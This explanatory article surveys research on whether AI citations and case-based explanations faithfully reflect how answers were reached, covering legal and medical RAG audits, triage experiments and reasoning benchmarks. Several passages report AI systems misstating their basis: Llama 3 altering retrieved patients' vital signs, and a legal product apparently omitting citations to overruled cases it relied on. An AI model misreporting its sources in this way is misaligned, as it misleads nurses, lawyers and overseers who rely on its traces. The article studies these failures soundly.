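### How a bad citation looks to a reader

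The errors were rarely obvious, because the links usually led to real documents. According to one Westlaw answer, the Supreme Court had treated collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan in *Robers v. United States*, a real case in which the court held the opposite. According to another, a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed, or that it was about *Second Life*, would have missed these errors.

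Sometimes the search returns the wrong document. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. The risk is greater in collections of nearly identical documents, such as non-disclosure agreements, where a clause from another company's agreement can look exactly like an answer. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 documents for clauses from non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong document. The share of failed searches may be lower, because one search returns several chunks and some may be right. The researchers reduced the errors by adding a summary of about 150 characters to every chunk to identify its source document.

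An out-of-date source is harder to spot because it may fully support the answer. In law, the cited document itself sometimes shows that the law has changed. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the state's supreme court struck down the ban. Ask Practical Law AI applied an abandoned standard for abortion restrictions while citing an article whose title mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*.

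### Audits of medical answers and AI search

Wu and colleagues used their GPT-4 judge to audit five models on 1,200 medical questions in early 2024. GPT-4 with web search did best. It had support from at least one of its sources for 69% of its statements, and 54% of its answers had support for every statement. Doctors checked 110 of the statements that the judge had marked as unsupported and agreed with the judge on 105 of them.

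Missing sources seem to have been a bigger problem than bad ones. More than a fifth of the answers from GPT-4 with search gave no sources, although the prompt asked for them, while only about 4% of its working links supported none of its statements. If the answers without sources were about as long as the others, they account for roughly two-thirds of the unsupported statements. Support also varied with the type of question: close to 80% of answers were fully supported for questions written from Mayo Clinic pages, compared with around 30% for questions from a Reddit medical forum.

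The published version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), covers seven models and 800 questions. Its results for GPT-4o with web search were similar, with about 30% of statements unsupported and nearly half the answers not fully supported.

Citations did better in smaller audits of narrower tasks. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament and Isolated Meniscal Injuries?* checked 25 journal articles that Gemini cited about knee injuries, and 23 supported its claims. One did not, and in another case Gemini presented the researchers' hypothesis as a finding. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in cardiology lists of up to ten. In longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were untraceable, all of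 them after the eleventh. That audit tested whether the sources were real and relevant, which doesn't establish that they support a particular claim.

AI search engines did poorly in early tests. Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023 that about half the sentences in the engines' answers were fully supported, according to Abbas and colleagues. Later tests cover deep-research products, which search repeatedly and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of these tests. In DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks based on real use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

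These figures don't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the two tests use different tasks and scoring, and DRACO penalises errors especially heavily in medicine and law. Both tests predate the models released this autumn, so someone choosing a product would do better to ask it their own questions and check fifty of the citations.

### Checking a source without trusting the model

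A citation keeps its main advantage despite these failures. Once the nurse has looked up the chest-pain rule, she can rely on the hospital instead of the model, so it doesn't matter to her whether the model's answer came from the retrieved text or from its training data.

Faithfulness matters more when the documents change. If the hospital shortens the time limit for an electrocardiogram from ten minutes to five, a model that answers from memory may still write "ten minutes" while citing the new rule. A nurse who trusts the link without opening the rule will miss the error.

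*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. A working link shows only that the source exists. Checking whether it supports the claim takes time, especially if the citation leads to a 200-page manual instead of a paragraph. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, show where sources conflict, and keep the effort of checking low.

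Judging whether a source is still valid and applies to the case at hand can take expertise. A lawyer has to know whether a later court has overruled a case, and a nurse has to know whether a rule for adults applies to a teenager. A reader who checks only the cited sources won't find a relevant one that the search missed, such as a separate rule for patients with diabetes.

A product's design can make checking even harder. Magesh and colleagues found several Westlaw answers that contained a rule from an overruled case but didn't cite the case. They suspect that the product added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked as overruled in its database. If so, it removed the link that would have exposed the mistake.

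## Testing whether past cases explain the answer

A past case gives the nurse a concrete comparison for her patient. She can see how the man with chest pressure differs from the woman in case A, whose pulse was slower, and decide whether the difference should change the triage level. Lawyers use precedents similarly. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) describes how American lawyers draw analogies with past cases and also distinguish them by pointing out differences that justify another result.

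This is a good argument for showing cases to people. It only explains the system's answer, though, if the system used the case.

### When showing the case is enough

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored case most similar to the new problem and copies its answer. That case shows what determined the answer, apart from the similarity weights. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) calls case-based reasoning inherently interpretable for this reason. A language model, by contrast, receives the case as text in its prompt, and the case may not affect its answer.

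Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that developers should not explain decisions with cases unless the system is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to it. In one of Dodge's examples, a model predicted whether defendants would reoffend. A separate program explained each prediction by counting the people in the training data with identical features and reporting how many had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these people had the outcome that the model predicted. The explanation therefore contradicted the prediction, and the model had evidently not decided by counting similar people.

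Dodge also warns that the recorded features limit how well similarity can be judged. In the triage experiments described below, a case held the patient's sex, age, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, mental state and main complaint. Two patients could match on all seven even if only one had diabetes, and a nurse reading the case could not tell.

One way to make the explanation faithful is to have a simpler, transparent model make the final decision. *Wrapper Boxes* describes a system in which a language model turns each text into numerical features, and the transparent model uses those features to decide from a known set of training examples. Across seven language models and two datasets, this was about as accurate as letting the original models decide. But the system only classifies text, and people usually use a language model because they also want it to adapt the old solution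 or write something new.

### How people rated case explanations

Gates and colleagues ran their 2023 user study with 89 participants, about 90% of whom had a background in science or engineering. Each participant went through 12 real pub visits and saw a prediction of whether the drinker was over the legal limit for driving. About half of the predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which ones. The system explained each prediction in one of four ways:

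- the most similar past drinker
- the same drinker, with a table of similarities and differences
- the same drinker, with the similarities and differences written out in sentences
- the same drinker and a counterexample, the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit

Participants rated each explanation on five-point scales for how well it helped them assess the system's decision, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system in future. Wilkerson later reported that the version with the table received the highest trust ratings. Its lead was significant only over the counterexample version, by about 0.3 points, and not over the version that showed the similar drinker alone.

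The researchers had expected the counterexample to help, because it shows how far the similar case applies. It may have scored low because it makes the prediction look less certain. If so, people gave lower scores to the version that gave them the most reason to doubt the system, which was wrong half the time.

Wrong predictions affected the ratings. Gates and colleagues described the evidence that these errors lowered trust as suggestive, while Wilkerson, in a summary a year later, stated the effect as a result. Either way, participants seem to have noticed some of the errors.

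These results do not measure faithfulness. The study used a conventional case-based system, so every prediction was based on the case shown on the screen. Trust varied with the layout and with whether the prediction was right, even though faithfulness stayed the same. A language model could show the same case and table beside an answer it had reached some other way, and participants would have no reason to trust it less because the screen would look identical.

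Some participants in the study filled in a form, while others answered questions one at a time as the system narrowed down the matching case, which exposed part of the search. This made no significant difference to any of the ratings. Gates and colleagues point out that designers could therefore use an opaque similarity measure without making the explanations seem worse. This is another reason for caution, because readers may not notice when they can no longer see how the system works.

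Other studies have been less favourable to cases. Dodge cites an experiment by Binns and colleagues in which people judged case-based explanations less fair than statements of what would have changed the decision. In another experiment, by van der Waa and colleagues, both examples and rules seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance.

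### The triage experiments

In 2024, Wilkerson and Leake tested whether cases help language models choose a triage level. They used ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 70B, a case bank of 102 emergency patients, and 25 test patients whose levels on the five-point Korean triage scale were in the dataset. A year later, they summarised the results in *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair* and followed them up with a newer model.

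Without cases, both models chose the right triage level for 7 of the 25 patients (28%), little better than guessing among five levels. In the most successful version, a program used weighted features to pick the most similar patient, and the prompt included an instruction to adapt that patient's triage level to the new patient. ChatGPT then got 15 patients right (60%) and Llama 2 got 14 (56%). These estimates are rough because there were only 25 patients. ChatGPT's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

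In another version, the models had to choose the most similar case from a list themselves before adapting it, and accuracy tended to be lower. Their choices matched the program's only 4% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. If each list held ten cases including the program's choice, picking at random would match it about 10% of the time.

Wilkerson and Leake treat the program's choice as correct and conclude that the models were poor judges of similarity. The models could have judged similarity in a different but sensible way, though the lower accuracy counts against that. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) found a related weakness in legal reasoning. The language models tended to call past cases relevant to the new one, and this tendency got much worse when the new case had fewer legally important facts to match. Even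 when a past case was relevant, they identified its important facts with only about 80% accuracy.

A reader can also rely on more of the trace when a program, rather than the model, picks the case. Anyone can then recalculate the scores and confirm why case A came first, so only the model's use of the case remains in doubt. If the model picks the case, the reader has to take that choice on trust as well.

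The rise from 28% to 60% shows that supplying a case changed many of the answers, but not that adapting the case worked better than copying its triage level. Wilkerson used nearest-neighbour retrieval as a baseline, but neither the 2024 summary nor the 2025 follow-up gives its accuracy. A reader would need to check the original conference paper for that figure before concluding that the models adapted the cases.

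Wilkerson reports that ChatGPT adapted the old level more often than Llama 2 did. If a model always copies the old level, the past case fully explains its answer, but the model is unnecessary because the retrieval program could have given the same answer without it.

### Misreported cases

Before any of these tests, someone has to check that the case the model describes is real. Wilkerson and Leake expected Llama 3 70B to do better than Llama 2, but when it chose a patient from a list of ten, it often changed that patient's details.

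In three versions of the task, the model had to pick the most similar patient, the two most similar patients, or the most similar patient and the most similar one with a different triage level. The table shows how often the model described a patient who did not match any record, with its temperature (randomness setting) at zero.

| Patient the model had to pick | First attempt | Same prompt again | With repair |
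|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar, on its own | 32% | 16% | 8% |
| Most similar, as the first of two | 32% | 16% | 8% |
| Second most similar | 68% | 56% | 12% |
| Most similar, before one with a different level | 32% | 24% | 0% |
| Most similar with a different level | 44% | 40% | 8% |

Llama 2 had made this mistake at most 4% of the time. Llama 3 did not make it when the prompt contained only one or two cases, which suggests that the long list was part of the cause. Wilkerson and Leake say the reason is unclear.

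The altered patients usually looked convincing, because those that could be traced to a real record had at most two wrong details. The researchers' correction prompt includes the example of a 55-year-old woman with eye pain. The incorrect version lists her heart rate as 80 and her blood pressure as 110/70, but the values in her record are 103 and 135/101. A nurse comparing a new patient with this example would think the woman's vital signs had been normal, and could draw the wrong conclusion even from a careful comparison.

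The repair program checks each description against the records. If most of the details match a real patient, the program sends the model that patient's record with a list of the differences and an instruction to correct them. Otherwise, it prompts the model to choose again from the list. After three failed attempts, it flags the case for a person to review. The program cut the number of misreported cases by 70% to 100% across the three versions of the task and five temperature settings.

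But accuracy also fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and temperature, stayed the same in one and rose in one. When the model picked a single patient at zero temperature, accuracy dropped from 40% to 28%, or from ten correct patients to seven. Wilkerson and Leake suggest that some of the altered patients were useful "ghost cases", invented examples that happened to fill gaps in the case bank.

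That is possible, but three patients are too few to establish it. Even if the repair changed only those three answers, all for the worse, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. The 15 combinations add less evidence than they seem to because they all use the same 25 patients. The repair adds messages to the conversation, which could affect the answer whatever they contain. The model may also have altered the old patient's details to resemble the new patient's. The researchers could test whether the wrong details were closer to the new patient's than the true ones were.

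An altered case does not explain an answer, even if the answer is right, just as a doctor who cites a patient who never existed has not explained a decision. A system should keep the model's own description of the case and highlight any mismatch with the original record. Printing the original record instead would give the nurse a real patient to compare, but it could also hide the model's changes. If the model had used a heart rate of 80 and the screen showed 103, the trace would misstate the basis for the answer, even though it described the old patient accurately.

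Similar checks exist in law. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues automate the evaluation of legal arguments that models write from past cases. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the argument contains nothing invented. A model can pass that test by describing every precedent correctly, even if it didn't use the precedents to reach its conclusion.

### Swapping the case

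Once the description matches the record, the next step is to change the case and see whether the answer changes too. Suppose the hospital records the triage level the system gives each of 50 past patients when the prompt contains the usual case. It then replaces each case with a similar one that had a different outcome. For the man with chest pressure, the replacement might be another woman with diabetes who came in sweating with a tight chest but turned out to have acid reflux, and whose record lists level 3 as correct. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The hospital runs the test on a copy of the system that isn't used for real patients.

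As in the hint tests, the hospital also runs the original prompts again to count chance changes. A few more swaps help to explain the result. These figures are invented:

| Case in the prompt | Result for 50 patients |
|---|---|
| The original case again | 5 answers change |
| A similar patient with the same outcome | 6 answers change |
| A similar patient with a different outcome | 35 answers move to that outcome |
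| An unrelated patient with a different outcome | 8 answers move to that outcome |

The answers followed the swapped case for 35 of 50 patients (70%), while only 5 of 50 (10%) changed on a plain rerun. Even if all five chance changes had landed on the swapped case's level, the swap would still account for 30 patients (60%). Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap, because McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.000001 even if none of the five patients whose answers changed on the rerun were among the 35.

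The other rows help rule out simpler explanations. Changing to a similar patient with the same outcome had little effect, so new wording alone didn't change the answers. The unrelated patient, perhaps someone with a sprained wrist at level 3, tests whether the model is comparing patients or just repeating whatever triage level appears in the prompt. If the sprained wrist had changed 33 answers instead of 8, the case would still be influencing the model, but not because the patients were similar, so the nurse would be studying a comparison the model never made.

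The 15 answers that didn't follow the swap need reading one by one. The model may have ignored the case, or it may have rejected it for a good reason, such as the new patient's pain having lasted much longer. An answer that includes such a reason is like a lawyer's argument for distinguishing a precedent. The old decision may also have been wrong, so following the case is not always desirable.

Legal researchers have run a similar test. In one part of *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave models an excerpt from an American court decision that cites a precedent, along with five possible statements of what the precedent decided. They then changed only the precedent's name, replacing it with "Doe v. Roe". The models chose a different statement at most 21.7% of the time, and one or more never did. The rest of the excerpt may have contained everything the models needed,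 so this result doesn't show that they ignore precedents. Changing only "case A" to "case X" on the nurse's screen would be just as uninformative, so the swap has to replace the patient's details and outcome.

Sadhu and colleagues also gave models the facts of human rights cases and changed which article of the European Convention they had to apply, from the right to private life to the ban on torture. The verdict changed 31.0% to 58.6% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 13.8% to 23.3% when the researchers only reworded the question. The models responded to the change of article, but an unchanged verdict is hard to interpret because the correct verdict may be the same under both articles.

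Their test on non-disclosure agreements deals with this problem. The researchers changed the contractual obligation in the question, then looked separately at the 12 of 30 contracts for which the correct answer also changed. Six models changed their answers for six to eight of these 12 contracts (50.0% to 66.7%), so a third to a half of the answers stayed the same when they should have changed. The sample is small and the models were open-weight, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The design is still worth copying, because an unchanged answer is much more informative when the correct answer is known to have changed.

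A successful swap shows that the case affected the answer, but not that the model's stated reason is the real one. If the model says that case A is relevant because both patients have diabetes, the hospital can delete diabetes from both descriptions and ask again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses such deletions to test explanations of answers to clinical questions, checking whether the answer changes when the cited concept is removed. Sweating and chest pressure might be enough to produce the same answer without diabetes, so it makes sense to delete the other shared features too, one at a time and then together. The condition-by-condition record that McConomy and colleagues had their models write could be tested the same way, by removing the evidence for one condition and checking whether the verdict changes.

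The swap would also help answer the question Stocker left open about the data-science agent, whose code overlapped little with the cases it retrieved. Replacing those cases with equally relevant ones that use a different method would show whether the agent takes its method from the cases, even if it writes all the code itself.

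## Accuracy with reasoning steps, with documents, and with both

An answer can be wrong even when its trace is faithful, so a hospital choosing between the approaches also needs to know how much each one improves the answers. In principle, reasoning steps help a model draw conclusions from information it already has, while documents supply missing information. The experiments mostly support this, but reasoning also helps models recall facts, and documents sometimes make the answers worse.

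### Where steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences that year. Each comparison tested a prompt that asked for reasoning steps against one that asked for the answer directly. Asking for steps raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, by 12.3 points on mathematics and by 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

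Published papers may favour methods that worked, so the researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On commonsense and reading comprehension, reasoning steps made little or no difference. Across the 13 datasets that tested knowledge, commonsense or everyday reasoning, only 59 of the 182 pairs of model and dataset showed a significant gain. Of these, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

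To find out why MMLU was an exception, Sprague and colleagues separated questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response from those without one. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. On the rest, answering directly was about as accurate as writing out steps. The rule is crude, because a model that writes out its steps is more likely to produce an equals sign than one that answers with a single letter, but it is a useful guide for models of that period. Writing out steps would probably help such a model calculate a drug dose, but help it much less to choose a triage level.

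The researchers then looked at which part of the work the steps improve. They had models turn each problem into a plan, written as a short Python program or a set of logical statements. The models then either stated the result immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or gave it to an external program to execute. Having a plan explained little of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and in most settings the external program did better still. The nurse's assistant would therefore calculate a dose better by writing the formula and letting a calculator do the arithmetic.

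### What changed with reasoning models

Those results come from prompting ordinary models. A reasoning model writes steps anyway, so an instruction to think step by step has less to add. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much, using MATH and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models had no documents. These are the results for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and its commercial GPT-5.2:

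| Model and test | Reasoning blocked | Default reasoning | With "think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, TriviaQA | Not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, Natural Questions | Not tested | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, MATH | Not tested | 90.4% | 91.6% |

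The instruction raised scores on the factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four reasoning models. Ma and Hewitt conclude that it helps with recall but not with mathematics. The three open-weight models fit that conclusion, since their MATH scores fell slightly, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points on both MATH and the factual questions. The same instruction greatly raised the scores of some older models, while its gains on these newer ones were only about a point.

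The reasoning itself helps far more. Blocking it lowered the three open-weight models' scores on the factual questions by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost 14.9 points on TriviaQA, whose questions seldom contain equations. These losses are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 2024 results, in which reasoning steps hardly helped outside mathematics and logic.

The size of the gain also depends on whether the baseline model really stopped reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with their thinking mode switched off. On yes-or-no questions, most of them usually gave only an answer. As the questions became more open-ended, the models were more likely to write out their reasoning before answering. Switching off the thinking mode therefore does not always produce a baseline without reasoning steps.

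### Why steps cannot supply a missing fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer an explanation of why reasoning helps with trivia. A model can have a fact stored in its parameters and still fail to recall it when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the key detail and having it supply that detail. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk, each in two wordings. To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer each of the four questions correctly most of the time.

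The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Thinking helped models trained to think recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly. It helped them recover only 5% to 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored. Some of those may have been good guesses, and others may have been stored but missed by the storage test.

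Steps can therefore help a model find a fact it has, but they can't create one. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a version of this. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while reasoning, and R its final answer. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

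Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reasoning comes entirely from the model, and the final answer entirely from the reasoning, so neither can contain more information about the correct answer than the model's parameters do. The proof also covers voting among many chains, because every vote comes from the same model.

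Suppose the hospital gave its cardiac team a new three-digit extension last week, after the model's training ended, and any of 1,000 numbers was equally likely. The model has no information about the number, so I(A; M | c) is 0. A standard result called Fano's inequality then sets a minimum error rate, where m is the number of possible answers:

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m = 1 − log 2 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.90

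The model will be wrong at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons. The formula's minimum is low, since a blind guess is actually wrong 99.9% of the time. Pasting the hospital's phone directory into the prompt solves the problem.

The calculation assumes that the answer can't be inferred from other information available to the model. This is true of an arbitrary phone number, but not of a dose that can be worked out from a patient's weight and a well-known formula. Many real questions fall between these cases, so experiments are needed to measure the practical effect of longer reasoning.

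Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without documents, and increased how much the models reasoned. For most models, accuracy did not consistently improve. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult questions, when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. Doubling the larger budget brought no further gain.

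Some models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one chain, it suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and finally stated the wrong date fairly confidently. Accuracy alone does not show this change, since a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. A comparison should report them separately because they are very different for the triage nurse.

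### Labour law with and without the statutes

US unemployment insurance law is a good test of whether documents help a model, because the rules differ between states and few people know them all. A team of lawyers at the US Department of Labor spends about six months a year compiling the differences into tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned these tables into a benchmark. Their main experiment used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law. The RAG system retrieved up to five sections of state statutes and regulations for each question.

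| Measure | No documents | RAG | RAG with CoT and a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.6% | 65.6% | 67.1% |
| Precision | 45.2% | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Recall | 51.5% | 80.6% | 79.4% |

Recall here is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the system answered "yes". Precision is the share of the system's "yes" answers that were correct. These differ from the citation measures of the same names.

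On average, RAG raised recall by 29 points and precision by 11.5, but these averages exaggerate the difference between the two gains, much of which comes from one model. Without documents, Gemini 1.5 Flash found only 11.4% of the correct "yes" answers, because it nearly always answered "no". With documents, it found 64.4%. Recall also rose more than precision for GPT-4o mini (13 points against 9) and DeepSeek V3 (18 against 10), but the differences were smaller. The RAG average also includes Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which have no score without documents.

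The three models tested without documents all did worse than a program that always answered "no". Such a program would be right about 58% of the time, since the published scores imply that about 42% of the correct answers were "yes". When given the statutes, the five models averaged about 66%, and some of their remaining errors were misreadings. For example, Gemini correctly gave Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days, but gave the federal threshold as 20 weeks, even though the two laws are worded almost identically.

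Documents tended to help more in states with smaller populations (the correlation was −0.40). They raised a score that combines precision and recall by 0.30 for Idaho and 0.05 for California. Hariri and Ho could not explain why states differed so much. The models may have seen more text about large states' laws in training, which would leave less for documents to add.

The small gain from CoT, 1.5 points of accuracy, is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning steps, because the ordinary RAG prompt already asked the models for their reasoning. The CoT version also asked for a citation and told the models to lean towards "no" if none of the retrieved sections seemed relevant. The models found no relevant section almost a fifth of the time, and in those cases recall was only 12%, so failed searches led to wrong answers about the law.

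### Medical questions and irrelevant passages

In medicine, documents helped even less. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half similar to those on the US medical licensing exam. Earlier tests, such as the MIRAGE benchmark, had mainly scored final answers, which shows little about where a system goes wrong. The experts therefore also judged the 16 passages retrieved for each question and how the models used them.

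| Model | Answers with no false statement, alone | With RAG | Exam questions correct, alone | With RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 62.0% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 38.5% | 49.4% | 45.8% |

GPT-4o's 6-point drop is a difference of 12 answers out of 200. A single false statement makes the whole answer count as false, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were false. When statements are counted instead of answers, the drop was 1.6 points. These results are modest evidence that documents made GPT-4o less accurate and fairly good evidence that they didn't help.

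The search was the main weakness. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved was relevant. Together, the passages covered a third of the points a good answer needed. The search did worse on the exam-style questions, whose long patient histories contain many details that can match the wrong passage.

An irrelevant passage can mislead a model by looking like evidence. Suppose the hospital's search misses the chest-pain rule and returns only the rule that a pulse above 100 means level 3. A model that would have chosen level 2 from what it learned in training may now choose level 3 because the returned rule seems to apply. In the medical study, 93.8% of Llama's statements were true when they cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.5% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. But irrelevant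 passages may turn up more often for difficult questions, which could explain some of the difference.

Another comparison in the study avoids this problem by tracking the same points with and without RAG. When an answer needed a point that none of the passages covered, Llama included that point 51.3% of the time without documents but only 44.8% of the time with them. The passages seem to have led the model to leave out points it could otherwise have made. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 64.2% to 62.1%. The random passages that Mazuryk and colleagues added to their prompts had done little damage, perhaps because text on an unrelated subject is easier to ignore.

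Kim and colleagues then tried two ways to improve retrieval. They trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. They also had the model draft an answer, then searched again using the draft, which is likely to contain terms that the question lacks. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, Llama scored 67.2% alone and between 63.6% and 66.0% with plain retrieval, depending on the number of passages. With both changes, it scored 76.2%. That is the best result from six settings, so it somewhat overstates the improvement, but it suggests that the documents had lowered accuracy because retrieval was poor.

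The benefit was smaller for the stronger model. GPT-4o scored 92.2% on MedQA without documents, and the repairs did not raise that score. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, they raised its score by up to 6.6 points.

### Searching while reasoning

Searching with a drafted answer already combines reasoning and documents. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) went further by having PaLM 540B alternate between writing a thought and taking an action. The model could search for a Wikipedia page by name, look for a word on that page, or give its final answer. It read each result before writing another thought and choosing its next action.

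They tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia pages, and FEVER, in which the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. They also tested reasoning steps without search, search without reasoning steps, and neither, so the experiment varies two of the three factors in the eight-condition design.

| Steps | Search | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 28.7% | 57.1% |
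| On | Off | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Off | On | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| On | On | 27.4% | 60.9% |

On FEVER, search raised accuracy by 1.8 points without reasoning steps and by 4.6 points with them. Reasoning steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 points without search and raised it by 2.0 points with search, so the two together improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On HotpotQA, search lowered accuracy with or without reasoning steps. The search tool was deliberately basic and usually returned only the first five sentences of a page, so a better one might have changed that result.

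To understand the HotpotQA scores, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from CoT and the same from ReAct. The incorrect answers failed for these reasons:

| Reason | CoT | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | Not applicable | 23% |
| Answer was right but didn't match the key's wording | 28% | 29% |

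With search, none of the wrong answers in this sample were due to invented facts, but more were due to reasoning errors. A common error was repeating the same thought and search even when they weren't working. Among the correct answers, 14% of CoT's traces contained invented material, compared with 6% of ReAct's. Readers who want to check the reasoning might therefore prefer ReAct despite its slightly lower score. The last row also shows that the scoring was too strict. Counting those answers as correct would put both methods at about 49%.

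The best results came from using one method as a backup for the other. On HotpotQA, the system started with ReAct and switched to a vote among 21 chains of thought if ReAct had not finished within seven steps. This scored 35.1%, compared with 33.4% for voting alone. On FEVER, starting with the vote and switching to ReAct if no answer won at least half the votes worked better, scoring 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for voting alone. The second approach is appealing because it searches only when the model's own answers are divided.

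In a more recent study, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about information that is hard to find. With a search tool, increasing the model's effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, higher effort used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens but left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. The extra effort with search can include extra searches, so the gains can't all be attributed to reasoning. Still, the theorem would lead one to expect this contrast, since a search can bring in information that the model's parameters lack.

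Reasoning helps much less when the retrieved text is misleading. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) compared models from the Qwen and Hunyuan families with thinking on and off. Without added text, thinking raised their accuracy by 9.9 and 13.0 points. With irrelevant text, Qwen still gained about 9 points from thinking, but with misleading text it gained only 2 or 3. With two misleading texts in the prompt, Hunyuan did worse with thinking than without it, and the models' accuracy with thinking on fell by 18.9 and 20.6 points. If a model retrieves the wrong triage rule, careful reasoning may therefore make it more likely to assign the wrong level.

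### Models trained to search

ReAct depended on a few handwritten examples in the prompt. Developers now also train models to decide when to search and what to look for. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese law in *Legal-R1*, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. One copy of the model, called the Lawyer, chooses whether to search for statutes, search for court precedents or stop. A second copy helps select and condense the results, and a third writes the answer. Only the Lawyer receives the additional training.

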